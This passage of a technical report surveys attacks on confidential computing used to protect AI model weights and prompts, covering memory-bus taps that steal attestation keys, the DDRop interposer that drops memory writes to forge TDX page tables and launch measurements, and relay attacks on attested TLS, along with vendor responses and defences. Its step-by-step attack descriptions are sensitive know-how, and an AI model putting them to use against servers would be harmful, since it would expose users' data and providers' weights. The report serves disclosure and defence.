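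The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, a service that uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. A malicious operator could use a forged report to join the service, obtain its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users. Goodin notes that the researchers ran these tests on separate copies of the services.

The tap is much less useful for reading a model's weights directly. A 16-byte block typically holds eight two-byte weights, with far too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary, and the program loads them only once. Prompts are more repetitive, but none of these demonstrations decrypted a prompt or any weights from the bus. For AI services, the main danger is theft of the small keys that unlock everything else.

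In another attack on Secret Network, the researchers took a private key from the network's own enclave instead of targeting Intel's attestation keys, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Customers' keys would therefore remain exposed even if Intel protected its attestation enclaves perfectly.

### AMD guests with Ciphertext Hiding

AMD's Ciphertext Hiding works inside the processor, so a tap on the memory bus still captures the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP guest with the feature switched on.

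The OpenSSL code was constant-time, as AMD and Intel advise, but such code can still write the same value to the same address twice, and a tap can detect the repeat. In his doctoral dissertation, Wilke had shown that changes in ciphertext leak information on SEV-SNP even without a tap.

On AMD, an attacker would have to tap the server that runs the victim's guest, whereas on Intel a key stolen from one machine could be used everywhere. Intel keeps its attestation keys in main memory while using them, where a tap can reach them, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*. On AMD, the security processor inside the chip signs the attestation reports, and the researchers did not extract its key. A key stolen from an AMD guest could still be enough to impersonate a service to its users. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's AMD-based system has additional protections against such impersonation, but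 did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the guest.

### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD consider TEE.fail out of scope, and neither plans to fix current chips. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so affected servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run. Intel spokesman Jerry Bryant told Goodin that full protection would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership", and that Intel was still looking for a better balance. NVIDIA replied that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs.

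Critics say this conflicts with the purpose of the technology. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the company that owns the server, and that company can open the server whenever it likes. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) likewise wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, added that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable data centre or "an attacker's basement".

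Others defend a narrower purpose. Rob Stubbs, replying to Schneier's post, argued that the main benefits are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of what code is running. He thought resisting physical attacks requires tamper-proofing like that of hardware security modules, the sealed devices banks use to store keys. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, called the aim of removing the need to trust the host "a bad one". In remarks quoted by the Ritual engineer, she said the real value is in making it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data.

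The vendors' technical documents mostly support them. AMD excluded such attacks in 2020, five years before TEE.fail, citing their complexity and cost. That reason is much weaker now that the equipment costs less than $1,000, and AMD's reply to the researchers did not address the change. AMD can fairly say it never promised this protection, but customers who accepted the old risk assessment should make a new one.

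Intel has been less consistent. Its white paper on Total Memory Encryption says the feature is meant to protect against "certain physical attacks", and a later white paper says the multi-key version used by TDX inherits many of its "mitigations against hardware attacks". Neither phrase is a promise to stop a tap on a running server, and Intel's more detailed documents limit AES-XTS's protection to attackers who see the ciphertext only once. A customer would have to read those documents closely to learn that keys sent over the bus are not always secret from someone tapping it, even though they are encrypted.

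The critics' strongest evidence is the industry's shared definition, published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) counts the infrastructure owner, and anyone else with physical access to the hardware, among the parties to keep out. It puts "bus and cache monitoring" in scope as a basic physical attack and excludes only long-term or invasive methods, such as examining a chip with an electron microscope.

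TEE.fail is a form of bus monitoring, so it seems to be among the attacks the industry said it would defend against. The consortium allows vendors to differ in "grey areas", but its examples are integrity, rollback and replay, and a passive tap involves none of these. The consortium's stated goal is to make access by the operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, the fall in cost from $170,000 to $1,000 matters a good deal, even though the vendors' own threat models haven't changed.

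France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) four weeks before TEE.fail. The paper distinguishes a malicious administrator, who attacks through software, from a physical attacker, such as a malicious cloud provider. It notes that companies often sell confidential computing as equal to running the work on one's own premises, although the chip makers exclude physical attacks. ANSSI advises using the technology as an extra layer of defence, but not relying on it if the provider itself may be hostile.

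That distinction resolves much of the dispute. In their documents, the vendors offer protection from an administrator at a keyboard, subject to the flaws and leaks described in earlier sections, but not from the company that controls the building. The marketing has often blurred the two. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations, besides the chip makers, whose assurances on this point were confusing, misleading or false.

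### Guarding the server and checking who holds it

Since current chips can't be repaired, the most direct defence is to keep attackers away from the hardware. Large cloud companies have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An insider would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a live server and leave, which the Ritual engineer considers hard to do without leaving traces or alerting a colleague. Physical security is a reasonable defence against one dishonest employee, but a poor one if the company itself decides to attack or a government orders it to. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a government could legally compel this.

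The researchers say they know of no use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is weak evidence that no one has used it, because tapping the bus alters nothing in memory and a forged attestation report carries a valid signature.

Customers can also restrict which machines they trust. An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip but not who has custody of it, so a server in a guarded data centre looks the same as one in a garage. Secret Network responded to WireTap by accepting only operators on a curated list. According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

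Several schemes are designed to automate this check. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that owns a server signs a certificate containing its processor's unique identifier. The customer verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests with TDX and SGX. The table compares TEE Anchor with three alternatives.

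| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Available, but intended only for cloud providers |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Part of Intel's attestation software by September |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members inspect machines in person | Machines in its registry | Early; inspection doesn't scale easily |
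| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that owns machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |

These schemes work well against an outsider who buys a server and taps it at home. The stolen key is tied to that server's identifier, so reports forged with it will not match a trusted organisation's certificates. But if an insider steals a key from a server on the approved list, the forged reports will carry an approved identifier and pass both checks. Sakurai leaves this case out of TEE Anchor's threat model and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. An AI company that rents servers from a large provider can therefore use the certificate to confirm which provider it is trusting, but it still has to trust that provider's guards and staff.

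Goodin reports that the researchers suggest making a dictionary harder to build by having software store a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, beside every 64 bits of data. This would double the memory needed, so 140 gigabytes of weights would take up 280. A developer could reasonably use it for a few private keys but not the weights. Customers can't apply it to the enclave that holds the PCK, because that enclave is Intel's software.

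If someone discovers that an attestation key was stolen, revoking it stops reports forged with it from passing verification, provided that customers check the updated revocation list. *SGX.fail* (Van Schaik et al., 2024) explains that Intel can in principle restore trust in SGX after a successful attack by updating the processor and its attestation keys. But a TEE.fail tap could expose the replacement key just as it did the old one, so recovery also requires removing the attacker's access to the server.

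An organisation that signs certificates for its own machines can revoke one without waiting for Intel or AMD. With Intel's ownership endorsements, it can also reset the server, which gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. But the organisation has to know which server's certificate to revoke, and neither step can recover weights that a key service has already unlocked for a thief.

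## DDRop: a device that discards memory writes

The tap in TEE.fail only records what crosses the memory bus. An active interposer also changes the traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that discards chosen writes to a server's memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, disclosed the attack in September 2026, ahead of the ACM CCS conference in November.

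The attackers need one short visit to the server to fit the device between the processor and a memory module, which takes minutes. They also need control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. After the visit, they carry out the attack entirely in software.

The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly labour. The team has published the circuit designs and firmware, so anyone who copies the device can skip most of the development. The device runs at the full speed of DDR5 memory. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory down to suit second-hand laboratory equipment.

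### One dropped write

The table uses the earlier example of a flag that is 1 if a certain user may download the model weights. It shows what happens when an administrator changes the flag to 0. The ciphertexts are invented and truncated.

| Stage | Normal server | Server with the write dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext in memory before the change | 5d02… (means 1) | 5d02… (means 1) |
| Ciphertext the processor sends | b7e9… (means 0) | b7e9… (means 0) |
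| Ciphertext in memory after the change | b7e9… | 5d02… |
| Value the program reads back | 0 | 1 |

The old ciphertext is valid because the guest's own key produced it for that same address. It decrypts to 1 without an error, so the user can still download the weights. The attackers don't need the key, and they don't have to copy the old ciphertext and put it back, because it is still in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest line is missing.

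The new value survives for a while in the processor's caches, so the guest reads the old value only after the processor has moved the cache line holding the new one out to memory and needs it again.

*CacheWarp* also left AMD guests with stale values, but AMD could fix that with an update because the flaw was in the processor. DDRop discards the write outside the chip, after the processor has handled it correctly.

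### Why earlier attacks don't work on DDR5

Two earlier attacks on memory modules, BadRAM and Battering RAM, relied on aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same memory location. Each module has a small chip that reports the module's size when the server starts. In BadRAM, disclosed in 2024, researchers made that chip report more memory than the module had.

Suppose a 32-gigabyte module reports a capacity of 64 gigabytes. The processor uses addresses up to 64 gigabytes, but the module ignores the extra address bit, so the addresses at 5 and 37 gigabytes reach the same memory cells. The processor protects the address at 5 gigabytes for a confidential guest but lets the hypervisor use the one at 37 as ordinary memory.

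The researchers used equipment costing less than $10 to fake AMD attestation reports and put backdoors into guests, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD and Intel responded with firmware that looks for aliases when the server starts.

Battering RAM (2025) got around those checks with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects addresses "with just a flip of a switch", according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The device costs under $50. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the interposer grounds two of the wires that carry row addresses to DDR4 memory, which forces those two address bits to zero.

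The researchers again falsified attestation on AMD, and on Intel they could read and write the memory of SGX enclaves in plaintext. SGX was an easier target than TDX, which gives each guest its own key. SGX encrypts all the enclaves on a server with one key, so the attackers' own enclave could decrypt another enclave's data.

Aliasing of this kind isn't practical on DDR5. DDR4 sends many address bits over dedicated wires, so an attacker can ground one wire and leave the rest of the address intact. DDR5 sends commands and addresses over the same few wires, spread over two clock cycles, so grounding one would corrupt several unrelated bits, including command bits.

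Altering DDR5 traffic is still possible, though. *REFault* had already described a cheap device that changes DDR5 commands in transit. Gloor, Jattke and Razavi built it and used it to study Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. All three later worked on DDRop.

DDRop exploits the way DDR5 handles errors. Each command comes with a parity bit, a simple check that lets the module detect if the command was corrupted on the way. The module discards a corrupted command and raises an alert on a separate wire. DDRop deliberately corrupts a write command and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write without the processor detecting it.

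### Taking over page tables on Intel TDX

A stale flag is useful to attackers only if they can find it and the guest's software depends on it. De Meulemeester and colleagues therefore targeted the Secure Extended Page Tables, which every TDX guest relies on. Only the TDX module may edit these tables, but they are stored in main memory, encrypted under the guest's key.

The attackers start a confidential guest of their own and use it as follows:

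1. They leave data in a page of memory that has the form of page-table entries. Their guest can prepare this data itself, because one key encrypts both its ordinary pages and its page tables.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to turn that page into a new page table. The module accepts and writes empty entries over the old contents.
3. The interposer drops those writes. The page keeps the prepared data, which decrypts into entries of the attackers' choosing.
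4. The attackers' guest can now reach any physical address in the server.

This works every time. It also doesn't depend on a bug in the victim's software, since the hypervisor uses only functions it already needs to manage guests.

Reaching another guest's memory doesn't let the attackers decrypt it, because that guest has a different key, but they can overwrite it. In TDX's default mode, logical integrity, the only check on a private read is the ownership bit on each cache line. According to Intel, this bit records whether the last write used a confidential guest's key, but not which guest's. The attackers write from a confidential guest, so the bit has the right value and the victim accepts the line.

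The researchers used this to turn on the victim's debug flag, which is in a control structure that the TDX module keeps for each guest. Anything they write there decrypts to random bits under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the flag. As with Fabricked on AMD, they can retry, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time.

Once the flag was on, the hypervisor read the victim's memory in plaintext through TDX's debugging interface. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, so the victim kept running with a normal attestation status.

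They don't need the victim's key for this last step either. Reading the original line with their own key gives them gibberish, but encrypting that gibberish with the same key reproduces the original ciphertext.

On an AI server, the plaintext would include users' prompts, the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, and any weights still in the guest's memory, but not weights that exist only in GPU memory.

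### Forging a launch measurement

The other demonstration forges a launch measurement, the digest a remote customer uses to check what software was loaded into a TDX guest. The TDX module records this measurement when the guest starts. Instead of targeting a victim's guest, the attackers start their own with whatever software they like, then use their false page tables to reach its control structure. The structure is encrypted under their own key, so they can write meaningful values instead of noise. They replace the launch measurement with that of a trusted program, and the TDX module issues a valid report containing the false value.

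This is probably the more serious result for a company that sends encrypted weights to someone else's servers, because the company's key service would release the decryption key to the rogue guest. Users who checked the report before sending a prompt would also be misled.

The usual extra checks wouldn't help much. The researchers broke an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), so requiring newer firmware would not exclude the machine. A certificate showing who owns the server would also match, because the report does come from that server.

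Unlike in TEE.fail, the attackers in this demonstration don't extract the signing key, so they can't forge reports on another computer. They have to keep using the server with the interposer in it, where someone might find the device.

### What cryptographic integrity prevents

Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode stops only part of the attack. The tag it adds to each cache line depends on the key of the guest that wrote the line.

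| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers' guest gains false page-table entries | Yes | Yes |
| The attackers switch a victim to debug mode and copy its memory | Yes, with a 50% chance per attempt | No |
| The attackers forge the launch measurement of their own guest | Yes | Yes |

The debug attack fails because the attackers write to the victim's control structure with the wrong key. With a 28-bit tag, the line they write would pass the victim's check by chance about once in 268 million attempts. The attackers also could not keep guessing unnoticed. Intel states that if the TDX module consumes a line that failed the check, the processor shuts down the protected mode in which the module runs. The attackers could crash the service this way, but Intel never promised that TDX would prevent that.

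The tag doesn't detect the dropped write because the memory module stores each tag with its line. When a write is dropped, the old ciphertext and the old tag both remain, and they still match. The false page tables and the forged measurement involve only the attackers' own key, so they don't cause a mismatch either.

Consistent with this, Intel's April 2026 paper says cryptographic integrity can help against attacks between guests "that do not involve replay". In 2025, Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx of the security company Fortanix told Intel about a potential attack on SGX that would need an interposer capable of replay. Intel acknowledged their report that October.

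Operators who share TDX servers among several customers still have good reason to turn the option on, because it protects one customer's running guest from another's. But turning it on shouldn't give a model provider much more confidence in an attestation report from a server that an attacker may have opened.

### What the researchers showed on AMD

De Meulemeester and colleagues list SEV-SNP among the affected technologies and say that DDRop can interfere with protected guests on AMD servers. Both case studies on their website, debug mode and the forged measurement, target Intel TDX, and they claim forged attestation only for TDX.

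CacheWarp showed that interference can still be serious. But exploiting stale values in the guest's own data is harder than turning on debug mode, because the attacker has to find a useful value and drop the write at the right moment. Turning on debug mode works whatever the guest is running.

BadRAM and Battering RAM both produced false attestation on SEV-SNP, and AMD's encryption, like Intel's, lacks freshness. AMD's customers therefore have no good reason to conclude that their servers resist active interposers better than Intel's.

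### The claim that hardware detects replay

Descriptions of confidential computing often say that the hardware detects replayed memory. In their 2026 benchmark study, for example, Asad and Grunseid define integrity as the hardware's ability to detect tampering "by replay, corruption, or remapping". They also say the technology keeps out people with physical access. Their test server used Intel TDX.

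The claim is correct for a hypervisor acting through the processor, as long as the access controls work, but not for someone who can interfere with the memory bus. Intel says that neither integrity mode prevents physical replay, and DDRop demonstrates such a replay by discarding memory writes so that the old data stays in place.

The mistake doesn't affect Asad and Grunseid's speed measurements. The two state that they did not audit any security property and took the guarantee as given. But a reader who relied on their description could wrongly conclude that a server in an untrusted building is safe.

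### The cost of restoring freshness

The processor can detect a dropped write only if it has a record of how recent each line should be. The first SGX processors kept that record in a tree of counters and tags, with the tree's top level inside the chip.

The cost of such a tree on a modern server is easy to estimate. In the SGX design, eight counters fit in one 64-byte cache line, so the lowest level takes up one-eighth as much memory as the data. Each higher level is one-eighth the size of the level below:

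1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7 ≈ 14%

A server with 1,024 gigabytes of protected data would need about 146 gigabytes for counters. The tags would take another 128 gigabytes if they were as long as in the SGX design and the processor stored them separately. In cryptographic integrity mode, Intel avoids using this extra memory by storing the tags in the error-correction space, so reading a tag also adds no memory traffic.

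Counters add memory traffic. The SGX tree had four levels in memory and covered 96 megabytes. Each added level multiplies the coverage by eight, so 1,024 gigabytes would need nine levels. In the worst case, the processor would fetch nine lines of counters to check one line of data, and a write would update the counters along the same path.

The average would be much better than that. The top four levels together take up less than 5 megabytes, which would fit in a cache on the chip. Programs that read memory in order would also benefit, because neighbouring lines share counters. Programs that access scattered addresses in a large memory would have the most overhead.

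A tree covering the processor's memory might slow language models on GPUs less than many other workloads. The GPU reads the weights from its own memory inside the package, so the tree would not slow those reads. It would mainly slow the guest's software and the copying of data to and from the GPU.

A chip maker could also protect only the most sensitive data. A page table needs about 8 bytes for every 4,096-byte page, so the page tables for 1,024 gigabytes of memory take up roughly 2 gigabytes. A tree over those tables and the guests' control structures would be far smaller than one over all of memory, and in principle it would block both TDX demonstrations. It would not protect the flag in the earlier example, which is part of the guest's ordinary data.

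### Intel's and AMD's plans

Either kind of tree would almost certainly need new processors, at least from Intel, since an update can't change the memory encryption engine in its existing chips.

De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it. The companies' responses to earlier attacks give little reason to expect a fix for current servers. AMD had already declined to mitigate TEE.fail. In October 2025, Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for Battering RAM, saying that its encryption does not protect against physical replay.

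In response to Battering RAM, Intel suggested using cryptographic integrity, which it offers on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. This did little to help owners of the affected machines, because Intel describes the attack as specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4, for which it doesn't offer that feature.

It's unclear from the announced plans whether future chips will prevent replay. Intel will phase out SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids server processors, and will add trusted I/O and post-quantum cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Trusted I/O protects the connection to devices such as GPUs, and post-quantum cryptography guards against future quantum computers. Neither would ensure that a read returns the latest data written to memory. AMD advertises physical attack mitigations for its EPYC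 9006 processors that might cover replay, but it hasn't explained them.

For now, the practical defence is to prevent anyone from installing the device, or to find it afterwards. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician or contractor could install one, someone could plant one or swap in a modified module while a server is in transit, or a government could compel access. A provider can inspect its memory modules on delivery and after maintenance, which would help against a dishonest contractor or a tampered shipment. A customer who rents the server remotely cannot inspect them and must rely on the provider.

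## Attestation reports relayed from another machine

If every signature in an attestation report is valid, the user knows that a genuine protected machine is running the expected software somewhere, but not whether that machine is the one receiving their prompt. In a relay attack, the attacker gets a real report from an honest server, passes it on to the user, and receives the prompt on a different computer. TEE.fail and DDRop produced reports with false contents, whereas a relayed report is accurate but describes another machine.

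### A GPU report from another computer

A confidential AI server produces one report for the processor and another for the GPU. The GPU's report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the confidential guest using it. In their TEE.fail test on dstack, Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap by attaching a genuine report from a GPU in another computer to a processor report they had forged with a stolen Intel key.

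The forgery was necessary because honest guest software would check the GPU itself. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes such a check in the service that runs AI on WhatsApp messages. At startup, the guest compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they don't match. The processor's report shows the user that this software is running, and so indirectly that the GPU was checked. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the user loses that assurance about the GPU.

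The guest could bind the two reports by putting a digest of the GPU's report into the processor's report, which has a field for data of the guest's choice. This would expose a GPU report that someone swapped in later. It wouldn't have stopped the dstack relay, because whoever forges the processor's report also fills in that field. NVIDIA could instead have the GPU sign the public key of the guest that is using it. An operator could then no longer use a report from someone else's GPU, but could still connect their own GPU to a guest they control. With either design, the user still has to trust the processor's attestation key.

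### What attested TLS has to prove

Some relay attacks don't require a stolen key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found such attacks in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that secures HTTPS.

An ordinary TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret and derive their encryption keys from it. The server also signs a record of the handshake with a private key that matches the public key in its certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report from the server and uses the report's free field to bind it to the connection.

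In a small example of the attack, each side picks a secret exponent, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23. The client picks 7 and sends 17. An attacker intercepts the message, picks 3 and sends back 10. The client and the attacker can then both calculate their shared secret, 14. The attacker also connects to the genuine server, which picks 5 and sends 20, and the attacker and server share the secret 19.

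The attacker can now decrypt each message from the client, read it, and re-encrypt it for the server. If the server's report covered the server's shared secret, 19, the client would see that it didn't match its own, 14, and disconnect. If the report covers only values that are the same on both connections, the attacker can pass it on to the client.

Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, expresses the requirement as a formula, given here in simplified form:

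Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) → x = y

If a client accepts a report that a server issued, the secret of the client's connection must match the secret of the connection on which the server issued it. Sardar defines three levels of this binding, depending on which secret must match. At level 1 it is the Diffie-Hellman secret, at level 2 the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and at level 3 the key that encrypts the client's data. Each level implies the ones below it.

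### Seven bindings that failed

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven values that a server could put in its attestation report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and report a formal proof that all seven are insecure. In the table, a nonce is a random number that the client sends once, and the early exporter is a value computed from the client's opening message.

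| No. | Value in the report | Where it was used | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design | Contains nothing from the server |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | No product named | Contains nothing from the server |
| 3 | The early exporter | No product named | Contains nothing from the server |
| 4 | The server's public key | No product named | Anyone with the matching private key can use the report |
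| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named | Contains nothing from the server |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated design | Anyone with the matching private key can use the report |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A proposed internet standard, since withdrawn | Anyone with the matching private key can use the report |

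None of the seven reached even level 1, according to Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina in *TLS and TEEs*, a response from the developers of Cocos AI, a confidential AI platform.

### What the attacker must already hold

With method 1, the attacker needs to intercept the user's connection and reach a genuine server. They forward the user's nonce to that server, get back a report containing it, and present the report as their own. They don't need any secret from the protected machine.

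When the report covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. This is the case in CVE-2026-33697, the published vulnerability in Cocos AI. It scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity and affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel, according to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*. With the private key, the attacker can run their own Diffie-Hellman exchange with the user and sign it as the server. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the attacker can then forward each request to the real service and return the real answer, so the user notices nothing.

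Cocos AI creates a new key pair for every connection, and the report also includes the user's nonce. The attacker would have to extract the key while the user's software waits for the handshake to finish, which makes the attack considerably harder. But Sardar notes that keys can also leak through bugs in the guest's code, or because someone outside the guest supplied them. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers can expose keys, citing a flaw that made some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They don't claim that this flaw exposed any particular service.

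An attacker who can steal a key from a guest can't always steal the prompt directly. The tap in TEE.fail recovered signing keys, but nobody used it to decrypt a prompt. With one stolen key, an attacker could use a relay to obtain a whole conversation.

Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that, because TEE.fail has no score and an attacker might first need an attack like Fabricked to get the key. Method 1 supports their conclusion much better because it requires no break-in.

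### How the companies responded

Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol's security depends entirely on the private key staying inside the guest, and that a sound design shouldn't rest on one assumption. They also stress that an attacker would need to defeat the guest's memory protection and also intercept the connection.

Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software runs containers in confidential guests, acknowledged in a July 2026 advisory that Contrast's attestation was open to relay attacks. In early September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed the problem under a separate number, CVE-2026-100835. The title implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix.

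Before Meta launched WhatsApp's Private Inference, the service's attestation reports contained no random value from the client. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could therefore save its report and TLS keys, then use them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta responded by adding the client's TLS nonce to every report.

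This stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but Sardar's first attack gets a new one each time. Meta's white paper, updated in October 2026, describes a report that covers both the nonce and the server's public key. With that design, the attacker needs the private key as well as the ability to forward the nonce. Sardar and colleagues still consider the design vulnerable, and Meta does not appear to have replied publicly.

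Press coverage blurred some of these differences. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) linked CVE-2026-33697 to Meta and Contrast, but the CVE entry covers only Cocos AI. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objected to headlines saying that the technology's core trust mechanism was broken and might have no fix. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, it argues that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The available fixes support that view.

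### Binding the report to the connection

The researchers' own repair changes the server's handshake signature to tie the report to the handshake. Miladinovic and colleagues say this would reach level 2 and plan to adopt it. Level 3 may be impossible during the handshake, because the key that encrypts the user's data depends on the server's last handshake message.

The server can avoid this limit by sending its report after the handshake, with a value derived from the finished connection's secrets. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, describes such a method, and Trail of Bits recommends it. Sardar knows of no attacks on it, but that isn't a proof of security, and the draft is not yet a standard. The IETF group working on attested TLS includes formal analysis in its charter, which Sardar says is a first for the IETF. Privasys, another affected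 developer, moved two of its programs to attestation after the handshake in September 2026.

The drawback is that the connection works before the user's software has checked the report, so the software has to hold back the prompt. TLSLatch, which Gu, Chen and colleagues built, does this automatically by blocking the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It attests the number that the server sends in each Diffie-Hellman exchange. In tests on a confidential guest with a Hygon processor, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing method that puts one encrypted connection inside another. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding must include a shared secret to prevent relays, but the number TLSLatch attests is public, so it would be useful for outside researchers to analyse the design.

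All of these repairs depend on trustworthy attestation hardware. Gu, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody can forge a report. An attacker who stole an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, could sign a false report for their own connection, and the binding would match.

### Diversion and proofs of location

A correctly bound report still doesn't show where the machine is. If two servers run identical software, their reports contain the same software measurements, and an attacker may be able to send the user to the wrong server, which is called a diversion attack. Both servers are genuine, but the wrong one might be in a building where the attacker can attach an interposer. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, the attack is possible because the server has no certificate from a recognised authority to establish its identity and its hostname isn't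 part of the measurement.

An ordinary web certificate would help, but it identifies the service, not the building. Certificates that tie a processor to its owner address that gap. Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor, his version of this idea, also prevents relays, because an attacker would need physical access to steal the server's private key. His argument assumes that keys don't leak in other ways. Sardar and colleagues say that relays succeed in practice "even without physical access".

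An ownership certificate also can't stop a relay that only forwards a nonce, because the forwarded report comes from a real processor in an approved data centre, so its identifier matches. Sakurai's argument covers only designs that bind the report to something like the server's certificate. Proofs of location therefore need to be used together with a sound binding.

Data Center Execution Assurance instead uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that can be a physical chip or software on the host. The guest's report authenticates the TPM's key, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM is its own. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed statement from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM, far longer than TEE Anchor's check. The user must trust both the provider and the TPM, which can have its own flaws.

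The Proof of Cloud alliance relies less on any one company. Its registration measures include physical inspections by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must vote to add a machine. Users still have to trust that the members inspected the machine properly and that nobody has opened it since.

Meta publishes the identities of its authorised servers in a log that Cloudflare maintains. Researchers can audit the log, so it would be harder for Meta to add a machine in secret. But Meta decides which machines to list and guards them itself. Participants in the IETF discussions have asked how a user's software would get the legitimate chip identifiers. In each of these schemes, the user has to trust whoever supplies them.

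## Confidential inference services: what stays exposed when the encryption holds

Prompts and weights can leak even when every hardware guarantee holds, meaning that no one has tapped the memory bus, the firmware has no flaws, and the attestation report correctly describes the machine that receives the prompt. The software inside the protected area handles prompts and weights in plaintext, and the people who write it, approve it or control its keys can make mistakes or abuse their position.

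Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running a model in such a protected area and lists what could go wrong. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company.

### A loader that contains no secrets

Confidential inference involves a model owner, a user and a provider that runs the servers, none of whom should have to trust the others. It aims to hide prompts and answers from everyone but the user, and the weights from everyone but the model owner. A service can achieve either aim without the other. For example, if the provider decrypts a user's HTTPS traffic before passing the prompt into the TEE, the weights stay hidden but the provider can read the prompt. Anyone buying a "confidential" AI service therefore needs to know what it hides and from whom.

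A small program called the loader runs inside the TEE. It loads the encrypted weights, gets their key through attestation and runs the model on users' prompts. The loader must work with any model and contain no secrets, because anyone with a copy of its image could reverse-engineer it. This also lets the parties show one another its code.

Anthropic describes an implementation that keeps most of the inference server, the software that handles requests to the model, outside the trusted part of the system, so engineers can change that code often. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine, and the server interacts with it as if it were a chip for running models. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is set up to sign only code that several engineers have reviewed. A bug in the outer server shouldn't expose the secrets, but a mistake in reviewing or signing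 could.

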